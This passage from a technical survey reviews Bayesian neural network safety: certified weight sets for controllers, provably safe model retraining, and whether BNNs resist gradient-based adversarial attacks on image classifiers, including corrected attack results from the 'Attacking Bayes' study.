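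With the robust likelihood, certified accuracy was as high as 73% on pictures of clothing for the same pixel change. On CIFAR-10, it was about 50% for changes of up to 1/255, compared with an ordinary accuracy of around 60%. The average distance that another verifier could certify roughly doubled on the digit and CIFAR-10 images.

None of this training rewards wide safe boxes in weight space. The IBP bound covers changes in the input, and each training step uses one exact weight vector. To make boxes easier to certify, training could give every weight an interval proportional to its standard deviation and apply IBP to those intervals as well. Such training would have to prevent the posterior from narrowing, because a narrower posterior would tighten the bounds without making the network less sensitive to its weights.

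## Certified weight sets as limits on a controller or on retraining, 2021 to 2026

A developer who controls how a BNN samples its weights can reject any sample outside a certified set, so that every network that runs is safe. The set's posterior probability then measures how much of the original posterior remains in use. In the methods described so far, that probability was itself the certificate, and all weights outside the set counted as possibly unsafe.

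Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, restrict the weights to a certified set in BNNs that control a system for an unlimited time. A high P_safe isn't enough for such a controller, because if it redraws its weights at every step, and each step has at least a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe action, it will almost surely fail eventually. A Gaussian posterior usually leaves some such chance, so they cut off its tails.

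### A set of states that the system never leaves

The system moves in steps. At step t it has a state x_t, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and the controller draws weights w and chooses the action π_w(x_t). The next state is

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π_w(x_t)),

where f is a known function. The developer specifies the possible initial states and the unsafe states. The weight box W contains all weight vectors in which each weight is within ε of its posterior mean.

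To prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state, Lechner and colleagues look for an invariant, a set I of states with three properties:

1. I contains every initial state.
2. If x is in I and w is in W, the next state is also in I.
3. I contains no unsafe state.

The system starts in I and no step can take it out, so it stays safe forever. For example, let the next state be x − wx, with w between 0.5 and 1.5. The system starts between −1 and 1, and states of size 2 or more are unsafe. Each step at least halves the distance from zero, so the interval [−1, 1] is such an invariant.

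The proof holds even if the controller draws new weights at every step. A proof for each fixed network would not cover this case, because switching between safe networks can be unsafe. For example, suppose one step turns the state (x, y) into (wy, (2 − w)x), with w between 0 and 2. If w stays fixed, two steps multiply both numbers by w(2 − w), which is at most 1, so numbers that start between −1 and 1 stay between −2 and 2. But if w alternates between 0 and 2, the state (1, 0) becomes (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and keeps growing.

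An invariant rules out this kind of growth. It also covers a controller that draws its weights once and keeps them, but it may be stricter than necessary for that controller. In the example, every fixed w is safe, yet no bounded invariant exists for the whole interval, because an invariant must hold even if w changes at every step. A controller that keeps its weights shares them across steps, and this sharing also complicates recurrent networks.

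### Finding the invariant

Lechner and colleagues represent the invariant with a small deterministic network g. A state x belongs to I if g(x) ≥ 0. They train g and check it in a loop:

1. Train g to be nonnegative at sampled initial states and negative at sampled unsafe states.
2. Search for a state x in I and weights in W for which the next state x′ is outside I.
3. If the search finds such a pair, add it to the training data and train g again. The training loss penalises g for keeping x inside and x′ outside, so g can either drop x or admit x′.
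4. Otherwise, search for an initial state outside I or an unsafe state inside it. Add any such state to the training data with the correct label and train again.
5. Stop when all the searches prove that no counterexample exists.

The proof depends only on the last round of searches. If time runs out before that round finishes, the algorithm as printed returns "Unsafe", although it has not proved the system either safe or unsafe.

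The searches are MILPs. As in the encoding of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, the weight intervals appear only as limits on each neuron's sum, which is exact because no two sums share a weight. Lechner and colleagues also handle negative inputs correctly. They split each state variable into x⁺ = max(0, x) and x⁻ = min(0, x), so that a first-layer sum s with mean weights M_j and mean bias m satisfies

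Σ_j [(M_j − ε)x_j⁺ + (M_j + ε)x_j⁻] + m − ε ≤ s,

s ≤ Σ_j [(M_j + ε)x_j⁺ + (M_j − ε)x_j⁻] + m + ε.

Ignoring the bias, this correctly gives a sum between −2 and −1 for a weight in [1, 2] and an input of −1. For a MILP solver to handle the whole search, f must also be piecewise linear.

They tested three tasks. The first is to keep a two-variable linear system near zero. The second is to balance a pendulum that starts within 30° of upright and must stay within about 52°. In the third, an agent has to avoid an approaching intruder, with three state variables. (As printed, the unsafe states in this task have the intruder still at its starting distance, which would make some initial states unsafe. The distance was probably meant to be zero.)

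Each controller has one hidden layer of 16 neurons. For each task, one version has uncertain weights only in the output layer and another has them in every layer. Without retraining on counterexamples, the search succeeded in one of the six cases, with a box of only 0.2 standard deviations. With retraining and extra states labelled by simulated runs, it succeeded in all six, taking between 40 seconds and 15 minutes.

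### Larger sets through a limit on the control signal

In *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers* (AAAI 2023), Zeng, Yang and colleagues first find a range of control signals that keeps the system safe, then look for weights that keep the controller within this range. The systems evolve in continuous time according to dx/dt = f(x, u), where x is the state and u is the control signal.

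The first step fits a polynomial p(x) to the network at the posterior mean. It then looks for the largest γ such that every control signal between p(x) − γ and p(x) + γ is safe. The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function B that is nonnegative at initial states, negative at unsafe states, and increasing along the system's motion wherever B = 0. The system therefore can't cross from B ≥ 0 to B < 0. Finding B and γ is a non-convex problem, so the solver may not find the largest γ.

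The second step draws up to 5,000 weight vectors and builds a box around each one. It divides the state space into cells and bounds the difference between the network's output and p(x) at the centre of each cell. It then adds the largest amount by which this difference can change within the cell. If the total does not exceed γ in any cell, it adds the box to the safe set.

All the boxes share one barrier certificate, so a controller may move from one box to another. Zeng and colleagues define safety only for weights that change continuously, which rules out jumps between separate boxes. But the barrier argument applies to each moment individually, so it also works if the weights jump occasionally.

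Take dx/dt = u, with initial states between −1 and 1 and unsafe states of size 2 or more. Let p(x) = −x and B(x) = 1.9² − x². At x = 1.9, any signal within 1.8 of −1.9 is negative and pushes the state back. At x = −1.9, any signal within 1.8 of 1.9 is positive and does the same, so γ = 1.8 is safe. For the controller u = −wx and states up to size 2, staying within 1.8 of p(x) requires |1 − w| · 2 ≤ 1.8, so w may range from 0.1 to 1.9. A controller with w = 5 would also be safe and would return to zero faster, but the set excludes it because its signals can differ from −x by more than 1.8.

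The next table compares the two methods on the tasks of Lechner and colleagues. The box sizes are in standard deviations on either side of the mean.

| Task | Uncertain weights | Box, Lechner and colleagues | Its probability | Central box, Zeng and colleagues | Probability of their whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Output layer | 2.0 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 0.93 |
| Linear system | All | 0.5 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 2.3 | 0.90 |
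| Pendulum | Output layer | 2.0 | 0.45 | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| Pendulum | All | 1.5 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 | 0.82 |
| Collision avoidance | Output layer | 2.0 | 0.09 | 3.4 | 0.99 |
| Collision avoidance | All | 1.5 | 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.0 | 0.95 |

Zeng and colleagues calculated all the probabilities. The three tiny ones correspond to networks with 97 or 163 weights and biases, but the layer sizes that Lechner and colleagues state imply 65 or 115. With the smaller counts, the three probabilities would be about 10⁻²⁷, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷.

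The probabilities in the last column need more caution because they may be too high. Zeng and colleagues remove overlaps between boxes with a procedure based on the 2020 paper of Wicker and colleagues, whose released code overstated the total. It is unclear whether Zeng and colleagues' code has the same error. The totals are at least possible for networks this small. With 17 uncertain weights, a single box extending four standard deviations either side of a random draw contains 92% of the posterior on average.

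Zeng and colleagues also tested six nonlinear systems with two to seven state variables. They report sets that hold 95% to 98% of the posterior, with central boxes of 2.6 to 3.0 standard deviations. The controller for the seven-variable system has only 145 weights and biases. Dividing the state space also makes scaling difficult, because ten intervals per variable would give ten million cells in seven dimensions.

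### What rejection does to the posterior

Rejecting every weight sample outside a set W replaces the posterior q(w) with q(w)/P(W) inside W and zero outside. This changes the probability of any event by at most 1 − P(W). If W contains 95% of the posterior probability, the restricted BNN behaves much like the original, but if W contains only 10⁻⁴¹ of it, the original posterior gives almost no information about how the restricted BNN behaves.

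Redrawing whole weight vectors until one is acceptable would also be impractical in the second case, since it would take about 10⁴⁰ attempts. If the weights are independent and there is a single box, the developer can instead redraw each weight separately until it falls inside its interval. This gives the same distribution and takes fewer than three attempts per weight, even for the narrowest box in the table.

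The larger drawback is the lost uncertainty. Truncating a Gaussian at two standard deviations reduces its standard deviation by 12%, and truncating it at half a standard deviation reduces it by 72%. Networks drawn from the narrow box are nearly identical, so their disagreement is no longer of much use for detecting unfamiliar states.

Once the first step of Zeng and colleagues' method has found γ, a simpler safeguard would be to clip the control signal to the range from p(x) − γ to p(x) + γ and leave the posterior unchanged. Any weights would then be safe. A certified weight set is still useful where the developer can't add such a filter, or where the network has to be safe without one.

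### When the BNN predicts the environment

Rejecting weights works only if the developer chooses which weights the system uses. In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Wicker and colleagues calculate the reach-avoid probability, which is the probability that a system reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe state. Zeng and colleagues describe the BNN in this work as modelling the environment instead of the controller. Discarding the BNN's unfavourable weights would only hide a risk, because the real environment may still behave as those weights predict.

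Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so errors accumulate from step to step, as they did from layer to layer in the chain of ten neurons.

As with P_safe, the guarantee depends on whether the model draws its weights once or at every step. If a box containing 99% of the posterior guarantees success over 50 steps, the probability of success is at least 0.99 for a single draw, but this lower bound falls to about 0.61 if the model redraws its weights at every step. A fixed but unknown environment corresponds to a single draw.

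### Retraining inside a certified region

Lechner and colleagues also sketched, but did not test, a use of the safe box during training. A learning controller would explore with weights drawn from the box, and after each update the algorithm would move the mean weights back to the nearest point inside it. The updated controller would be safe because its weights would still lie in the certified box.

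*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar approach for ordinary networks. Retraining a network on a new task can destroy what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedies discourage harmful changes but don't guarantee against them. With this approach, the developer certifies a region of weights around the trained network before knowing the next task.

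They call a connected set T of weight vectors a locally invariant domain if it contains the trained weights and every θ in T satisfies

E[φ(θ, x, y)] ≤ δ.

The function φ measures the error on an input x with label y, and the average is over the old task's data. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, δ = 0.1 requires at least 90% accuracy. The developer can then use any training method, projecting the new weights it produces back into T. If T is a box, the projection clips each weight to its interval. For example, if a weight may range from 0.4 to 0.7 and training gives 0.9, it becomes 0.7.

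The aim is to find the largest such region, because a larger region leaves more room for learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a box and bound the error on each example with IBP, treating the weights as uncertain and the input as fixed. They then look for a saddle point of

size(T) + λ(δ − average IBP bound on the error),

increasing it by changing the ends of the intervals and decreasing it by changing the multiplier λ ≥ 0. If the error bound exceeds δ, λ grows and the box shrinks. (Both update formulas in the paper have the wrong sign.) Accuracy changes in jumps, which gradient methods can't follow, so the search uses the probability of the correct class instead. A final check of the finished box uses the actual accuracy. The bound is conservative even if IBP is exact for each example, because it lets every example have its own worst weights.

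The certificate concerns average performance, and its proof depends on a sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, N independent examples prove the limit δ with confidence 1 − β if the certified error on the sample is at most

δ − √(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the deduction is 0.039. This deduction is valid only if the box doesn't depend on the sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out data, but their printed algorithm uses the same dataset for training and the box search. They also save several boxes during the search. A guarantee for ten boxes at once requires ln(10/β) in the formula, which raises the deduction to 0.051.

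### The room left for learning

A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In a test with two tasks, the boxes that allowed the best performance on the second task appeared early in the search, although the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the search widens the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output and leaves almost no room for the weights that the next task needs. They therefore save boxes during the search and can choose among them when the new data arrive.

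A box can also exclude good weights because of its shape. Suppose y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has learned the weights (1, 1), and the old task requires its output at (1, 1) to stay between 1.8 and 2.2. A new task requires an output of 2 at (1, 0). The weights (2, 0) satisfy both requirements, but the largest certified box centred on the trained weights lets each weight move by only 0.1, so the output at (1, 0) can reach only 1.1. The framework also allows zonotopes, whose slanted sides could let one weight rise as the other falls, but the printed algorithms use boxes.

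The network lost much of its plasticity, or ability to learn something new, in a test on handwritten digits. It was trained on one pair of digits and then another, and had to recognise them without being told which pair an image came from. With the ordinary box, it reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair. Freezing 82.5% of the weights before the search raised this to 73%, but choosing which weights to freeze required some data from the second pair. Without such data, the best result was 39%. Accuracy in these settings varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 percentage points.

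With each new task, the developer keeps only the weights that are safe for all tasks so far, so the permitted box can never grow unless the search is allowed to use stored data from earlier tasks. IBP's bounds also become looser as intervals pass through more layers, which can leave the early layers nearly frozen.

For photographs, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues retrained only the classifier on top of a fixed image network. For hate speech and the sentiment of multilingual posts, they retrained a linear layer on top of fixed text representations from large models. The IBP bound on each example is exact for a single linear layer, so these tests are much easier than certifying a whole network. They obtained useful guarantees for the old task, but the tests don't support their suggestion that the method could preserve the alignment of a large language model when customers fine-tune it.

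The method took 43 seconds to train on two digit tasks, compared with 16 for ordinary training. The box search took 13 of the 27 extra seconds, just under half, although the paper attributes most of the extra time to it. InterContiNet, an earlier method that starts with wide weight intervals and shrinks them, took 70 seconds.

### Safe actions on an old task

In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) apply the method to reinforcement learning, where a network called a policy learns from rewards which actions to choose. They certify every relevant state of a small grid world, so the guarantee needs no statistical deduction.

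The developer labels an action as unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. A state is critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe. The method assumes that every critical state also has a safe action, and the policy must choose a safe action there. Looking one step ahead is then enough, because a policy that never takes an unsafe action never enters an unsafe state.

The search again needs a smooth condition, here a threshold on the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions, the most probable action must be safe when their total probability exceeds M/(1 + M). With three safe actions out of four, the threshold is 0.75. Above it, the safe actions average more than 0.25 each and the unsafe one has less than 0.25. Anisimov and colleagues centre a box on the trained policy's weights and maximise the sum of the logarithms of its half-widths, using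 IBP to check that the condition holds in every critical state. During later training, they clip the weights to this box after each update.

The baselines were unrestricted retraining and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that were important for the old task. In Frozen Lake, the policy must reach a goal without falling into a hole. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. In the new task, the holes or apples are in different places.

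| Environment | Method | Critical states with a safe choice, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | Unrestricted | 88% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 94% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | Unrestricted | 49% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 79% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5 | Unrestricted | 93% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
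| | EWC | 93% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The restriction did not lower the success rate on the new task in the two smaller environments. The drop to 0.88 on the largest grid is weak evidence of a trade-off. Anisimov and colleagues report ten runs per setting, but a mean of 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.33 matches seven successes in eight runs, so a single failure may explain the drop.

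After retraining, a policy can remain safe on the old task but perform worse at it. In Poisoned Apple, for example, a policy can avoid every poisoned apple but no longer collect some of the good ones. The original policy scored 1.96 on the old task, and SafeAdapt's policy scored less than half of that after retraining.

The certificate also covers only the old task's hazards, so the policy can still fall into the new task's holes while it learns where they are. Even on the old task, the certificate applies only if the policy always takes its most probable action, since a policy that samples actions according to their probabilities can still choose an unsafe one.

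## Whether robustness to one kind of change brings robustness to the other

If robustness to weight changes implied robustness to input changes, or the reverse, one proof or one training run could cover both. At a single input, only one of these implications holds.

### What holds at a single input

Let the first layer compute the sums Wx + b, where x is not zero. Changing the input by δ shifts the sums by Wδ. Changing the weights by

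ΔW = (Wδ)xᵀ / ‖x‖²

shifts them by the same amount, because xᵀx = ‖x‖² and therefore ΔW·x = Wδ. The later layers receive only the sums, so the output is the same too. Every input change therefore has a matching weight change.

In the other direction, a weight change ΔW shifts the sums by ΔW·x. An input change δ can reproduce this shift only if Wδ = ΔW·x has a solution, that is, if the shift lies in the range of W, the set of vectors that Wδ can equal. If the layer has more neurons than inputs, some shifts always lie outside this range.

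For example, let y = ReLU(w₁x) − ReLU(w₂x) with both weights equal to 1. The output is zero for every x, so changing the input has no effect. But changing the weights to 1.1 and 0.9 gives y = 0.2x for positive x, because one term grows and the other shrinks, so they no longer cancel.

A weight certificate at x therefore implies an input certificate at x. Suppose the output is safe whenever each first-layer weight changes by at most d, and let R be the largest sum of absolute weights into any first-layer neuron. An input change of up to ε per coordinate shifts no sum by more than εR. To produce the same shift, each weight needs to change by at most εR/‖x‖₁, so the output is also safe for input changes up to

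ε = d‖x‖₁/R.

In the earlier single-neuron example, this is 0.1 per pixel. Certifying inputs this way doesn't save work, though, because the weight certificate covers more shifts and is harder to prove.

The matching weight change also differs from input to input. At another input x′, the ΔW above shifts the sums by Wδ times (x·x′)/‖x‖², which is zero if x′ is perpendicular to x. Since the network uses the same weights for every image, it can keep a low average loss under every small weight change and still be vulnerable to separate attacks on each image.

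Biases are an exception, because adding Wδ to them has the same effect as adding δ to every input. Tolerance to bias changes therefore protects against one fixed change applied to all images.

### Changing the weights during adversarial training

The usual defence against input attacks is adversarial training, which attacks the training images and then trains the network on the results. Networks trained this way often resist attacks much better on their training images than on new ones. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, tried to narrow this gap by also changing the weights during training. Their objective is to choose w so as to minimise

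max over v of the average over i of [ max over x′ near xᵢ of loss(f_{w+v}(x′), yᵢ) ],

where v is a small change to the weights. In practice, the method first attacks the images and then looks for the weight change that most increases the loss on the attacked images. Tsai and colleagues call this a double perturbation and describe the resulting improvement against input attacks as an empirical finding.

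The single-input argument doesn't explain this improvement, because v is the same for every image in a batch. The method also keeps the ordinary input attacks, so its success doesn't show that weight changes could replace them.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) studied the same relationship in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They measured how much the loss on attacked images rises when the weights change, either at random or in a direction chosen to raise the loss. Flatter networks, whose loss rose less, tended to resist attacks better on new images. This is a correlation, so flatness may be a by-product of whatever made training succeed. Because of the rescaling problem described earlier, such comparisons need to measure weight changes relative to the size of the weights.

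### Input-robust networks with faulty weights

Both of these studies test whether tolerance to weight changes helps against input attacks. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) test the reverse, whether robustness to input attacks helps a network tolerate weight changes. They trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, with and without adversarial training, and then set a growing share of its weights to zero to imitate stuck memory cells.

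Adversarial training helped against attacks, as expected. With no faults, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 98.4% of the unchanged digits, and 91.2% under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. But its accuracy on unchanged digits began to fall at lower fault rates than the ordinary network's, and the gap became noticeable after 20% faults. Dangarikar and Merkel cite an earlier study that found the same pattern in fully connected networks.

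They suggest that adversarial training produces a decision boundary that works well against input attacks but is fragile when weights fail, though they say their results don't prove this. The difference in training time is a simpler possible cause. The ordinary network trained for 10 epochs (passes through the data), while the adversarially trained one had another 5 epochs with attacked images.

Results at intermediate fault rates varied widely between runs. With 40% of the weights at zero, the adversarially trained network had a mean accuracy of 70.4% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 31.1 points. Four runs near 84% and one near 15% would give about these figures.

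This variation also makes it hard to judge the effect of pruning, which permanently removes the smallest weights. The network with 40% of its weights pruned kept 93.6% accuracy when 40% faults were added, 23 points more than the unpruned one. The standard error of this difference is about 14 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 80% faults, every version's accuracy was close to that of random guessing.

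These faults are random and large, whereas a weight certificate usually covers the worst of many small changes, so the study is only weak evidence about certified tolerances. It is still a reason not to assume that adversarial training protects a network on unreliable hardware. Training with simulated hardware distortions, as Fang and Wang did, addresses that problem more directly.

### Why averaging might defeat an attack

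Variational training exposes a BNN to weight noise, since each training step uses weights drawn from the current posterior. If tolerance to weight changes carried over to input changes, BNNs should resist attacks better than deterministic networks. Several papers claim that they do, and the best-developed explanation is that averaging over the posterior cancels the gradients that attackers use.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and changes each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within ε. Both attacks need a gradient that reliably indicates which pixel changes increase the loss.

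Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argue as follows:

1. Real data occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. With unlimited data and a large enough network, training brings the loss to zero everywhere on this surface. The gradient along the surface is then zero, and any remaining gradient points away from it.
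2. The data don't determine what the network does off the surface. For every network with an off-surface gradient v, there is another that fits the data equally well and has the gradient −v.
3. If the prior is uninformative, the posterior gives both networks the same weight, and their gradients cancel in the average.

The third step also needs the networks with gradient v to have the same total probability as those with gradient −v, which doesn't follow from each network having an opposite. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, acknowledge this gap and describe the earlier result as a conjecture. They then prove it for infinitely wide networks with normal priors, an exact posterior, and data that lie in a linear subspace, which is a flat surface through the origin.

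An infinitely wide BNN behaves like a Gaussian process, whose average prediction at x is a weighted sum of similarities K(x, xᵢ) to the training inputs. In the simplest case, K is a function g of the inner product x·xᵢ. If x moves in a direction v perpendicular to the subspace containing the training inputs, K changes at the rate g′(x·xᵢ)(v·xᵢ), which is zero because v·xᵢ = 0 for every training input.

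The cancellation can also happen without infinite width, as a two-pixel example shows. Let y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with standard normal priors, and suppose the second pixel is black (zero) in all the training data. The data contain no information about w₂, so it keeps its prior. Changing x₂ changes the output of almost every individual network, but it doesn't change the average prediction, because w₂ has mean zero. If "safe" means that changing x₂ by up to 0.5 moves the output by at most 0.5, P_safe is 0.68. A device that draws one network and keeps it therefore doesn't get the protection that averaging provides.

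If the training data lie in a subspace, a symmetry argument removes the need for infinite width in fully connected networks. Let M be the reflection that leaves the subspace unchanged and reverses every direction perpendicular to it. Replacing the first-layer weights W with WM gives a network whose output at x is the original network's output at Mx, so the two networks agree on all the training data. If the first-layer weights have independent normal priors with mean zero and equal variance, the two networks also have the same prior density, and the exact posterior is symmetric under this replacement. The averaged prediction is therefore the same at x and Mx, so its slope perpendicular to the subspace is zero on the subspace.

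Assuming a flat surface is therefore more restrictive. Pixels that are black in every image satisfy this assumption, but other features of real images generally don't lie in a flat subspace. For curved surfaces, Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately, because nearby training points usually have the most influence on a prediction.

Even exact cancellation of the gradients at the data doesn't guarantee robustness at a distance ε from them. The function 1 − 100t² has zero slope at t = 0, but it falls from 1 to 0 by t = 0.1. Bortolussi and colleagues plot the average slope for a small regression problem and find that it is zero on the data surface but not off it. PGD often starts from a random point near the image, where the gradient may be useful to the attack.

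A real BNN also averages only a limited number of networks. Suppose 500 pixels are always black in the training data and their weights in a linear model keep standard normal priors. The average of each of these weights over 100 networks is typically about 0.08 in size. If negative pixel values are allowed, an attacker who knows the 100 networks can use FGSM to move each of these pixels by 0.1 and shift the average output by about 4, compared with about 40 for a single network. Averaging reduces the effect tenfold but doesn't remove it. Carbone and colleagues themselves warn that very small gradients can still produce effective attacks, because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient.

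### The disputed tests

Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 images with pixel changes of up to 0.1, using 250 networks from the posterior to compute each gradient. On digits, the BNN trained with HMC had an accuracy of 96.0% under FGSM and 97.0% under PGD. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 0.1 reduced its accuracy to 85.0%. Random changes lowered accuracy more than either gradient attack in three of the four combinations of dataset and training method.

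They took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished. The random changes obeyed the same size limit, so the accuracy under the worst permitted changes could be at most 85.0% on those images. The attack was therefore too weak for the 97.0% to show that the network was robust.

In the 2022 tests, Bortolussi and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and the same limit of 0.1 for digits. Accuracy under PGD was 86.4% with HMC, 50.8% with variational inference and 33.4% for the deterministic network. On unchanged digits, the HMC network was the least accurate of the three, at 91.4% compared with 98.4% for the deterministic one.

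Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind the 2020 and 2022 papers and found three faults that weaken the attacks:

- **A repeated softmax.** The BNN already outputs probabilities, but the attack's loss function applied the softmax to them again. With two classes, this turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.73, which distorts the gradient.
- **Averaging in the wrong place.** The attack averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses. It should have computed the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction, since that is what the attacker wants to change.
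- **Numerical failure.** The scores before the softmax were so large that many gradients became exactly zero.

An example with two classes and two networks shows the second fault. One network still gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and the other, already fooled, gives it 0.01. The averaged gradient gives the fooled network about ten times as much weight as the other, whereas the correct gradient gives the unfooled network about nine times as much weight as the fooled one. The 2022 paper includes the averaged gradient in its definition of the attack, so this was a deliberate choice, not a coding error.

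After correcting the faults, Feng and colleagues reduced accuracy on digits from the published 97.0% to 2.2% for HMC, and from 93.8% to 0.1% for variational inference. But some of the drop must come from larger changes to the images, because the original attacks changed pixels by up to 0.1, while the new ones changed them by up to 0.3, according to the appendix of *Attacking Bayes*.

Their own tests are more informative because they included a deterministic network under the same conditions. They trained four kinds of BNN and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD, limiting perturbations to 0.3 for digits, 0.1 for pictures of clothing and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the attack. The last Bayesian method, function-space variational inference, fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of treating each weight separately.

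| Training | Digits | Digits, PGD | Clothing | Clothing, PGD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 | 0.6 | 92.3 | 6.7 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 | 0.5 | 93.0 | 5.4 | 94.1 | 4.2 |
| Variational inference | 99.2 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 5.5 | 94.8 | 5.3 |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.3 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 5.5 | 93.5 | 5.2 |
| Deterministic | 99.3 | 1.1 | 92.3 | 8.0 | 93.5 | 4.7 |

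No Bayesian method had a meaningful advantage. Attacks this large defeat almost any network that hasn't been specially trained, so testing only with them could miss a modest benefit against smaller attacks. Feng and colleagues therefore also varied the attack size and the training settings, and found no marked advantage for BNNs against smaller attacks either.

### Using uncertainty to detect attacks

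A BNN that misclassifies attacked images could still be useful if it were uncertain about them. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, discarded those the BNN was most uncertain about, and averaged its accuracy on the rest over many rejection rates. If the BNN classifies all the clean images correctly and all the attacked ones wrongly, discarding the attacked images first scores 87.5%, discarding images at random scores 50%, and discarding the clean images first scores 12.5%. Their strongest attack first changes the predicted class and then reduces the BNN's uncertainty.

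On digits, this attack reduced the score to between 17.5% and 27.3% for the three approximate methods, so those BNNs were more confident about attacked images than about clean ones. HMC scored 60.2%, which is better than random, although Feng and colleagues say that all the methods come close to the minimum. On clothing, HMC scored 41.3% and the others scored less than 29%.

HMC was also more robust than the other three when the task was to reject pictures of clothing mixed with digits. Attacks on the clothing pictures lowered its score from 83.9% to 47.2%, and lowered the others' scores to 20% or less. This agrees with the view of Bortolussi and colleagues that a more accurate posterior gives more protection, though the protection here is still poor.

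Earlier evidence that dropout could help detect attacked images came from a 2018 study by Smith and Gal, which used photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found that the study's code let the network use the statistics of each batch of images, which could reveal which batch had been attacked. The code also clipped the noisy comparison images to values between 0 and 1, although the pixels ran from 0 to 255. With these errors and a repeated softmax corrected, detection was no better than chance.

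The code for *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* also repeats the softmax and averages the gradients, according to Feng and colleagues. The paper's accuracies under attack, including the figure of about 80% on digits quoted earlier, are therefore probably too high. Its certified accuracies come from interval bounds and don't depend on how well an attack works.

### Where the claims conflict

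The mathematical results and the successful attacks are compatible. Feng and colleagues say explicitly that they don't contest the theory in the infinite limit. They attacked finite convolutional networks trained on real images, mostly with approximate posteriors. Even their HMC posterior may be a poor one, since the appendix describes a run that discarded its first 100 samples and kept the next 100. (That run reached about 96% accuracy on digits, whereas the main table has 99.3%, so it is unclear which settings produced the main result.)

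The claims about practical networks do conflict. Carbone and colleagues expected averaging to provide "considerable protection" in accurate networks of ordinary size, but the corrected attacks showed none. The attacks are the better evidence, because a successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable, while a failed attack proves very little.

It is less certain how much HMC protects a wide, fully connected network against small changes. The 86.4% from 2022 was measured with the weaker attack, and *Attacking Bayes* has no corrected result for the same network at the same limit of 0.1. Bortolussi and colleagues also found that BNNs resisted an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients. But that attack estimates gradients from small differences in the loss, so a numerically flat loss could make it fail too.

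Certificates avoid the problem of weak attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, 2021) reports that a BNN trained with VOGN, a variational method, had significantly stronger certified decision robustness than the same network with ordinary training. This is the best evidence in favour of BNNs, but it compares lower bounds on robustness, so the ordinary network may be equally robust and just harder to certify.

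More recent papers treat Bayesian training alone as insufficient for robustness to attacks. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) cites the conclusion of *Attacking Bayes* that Bayesian training doesn't guarantee resistance, and develops attacks on Bayesian regression. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) uses an ordinary BNN as the undefended baseline, and its tests include the two-stage attack of Feng and colleagues. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) finds that a posterior whose likelihood includes input attacks is consistently more robust than the classical posterior.
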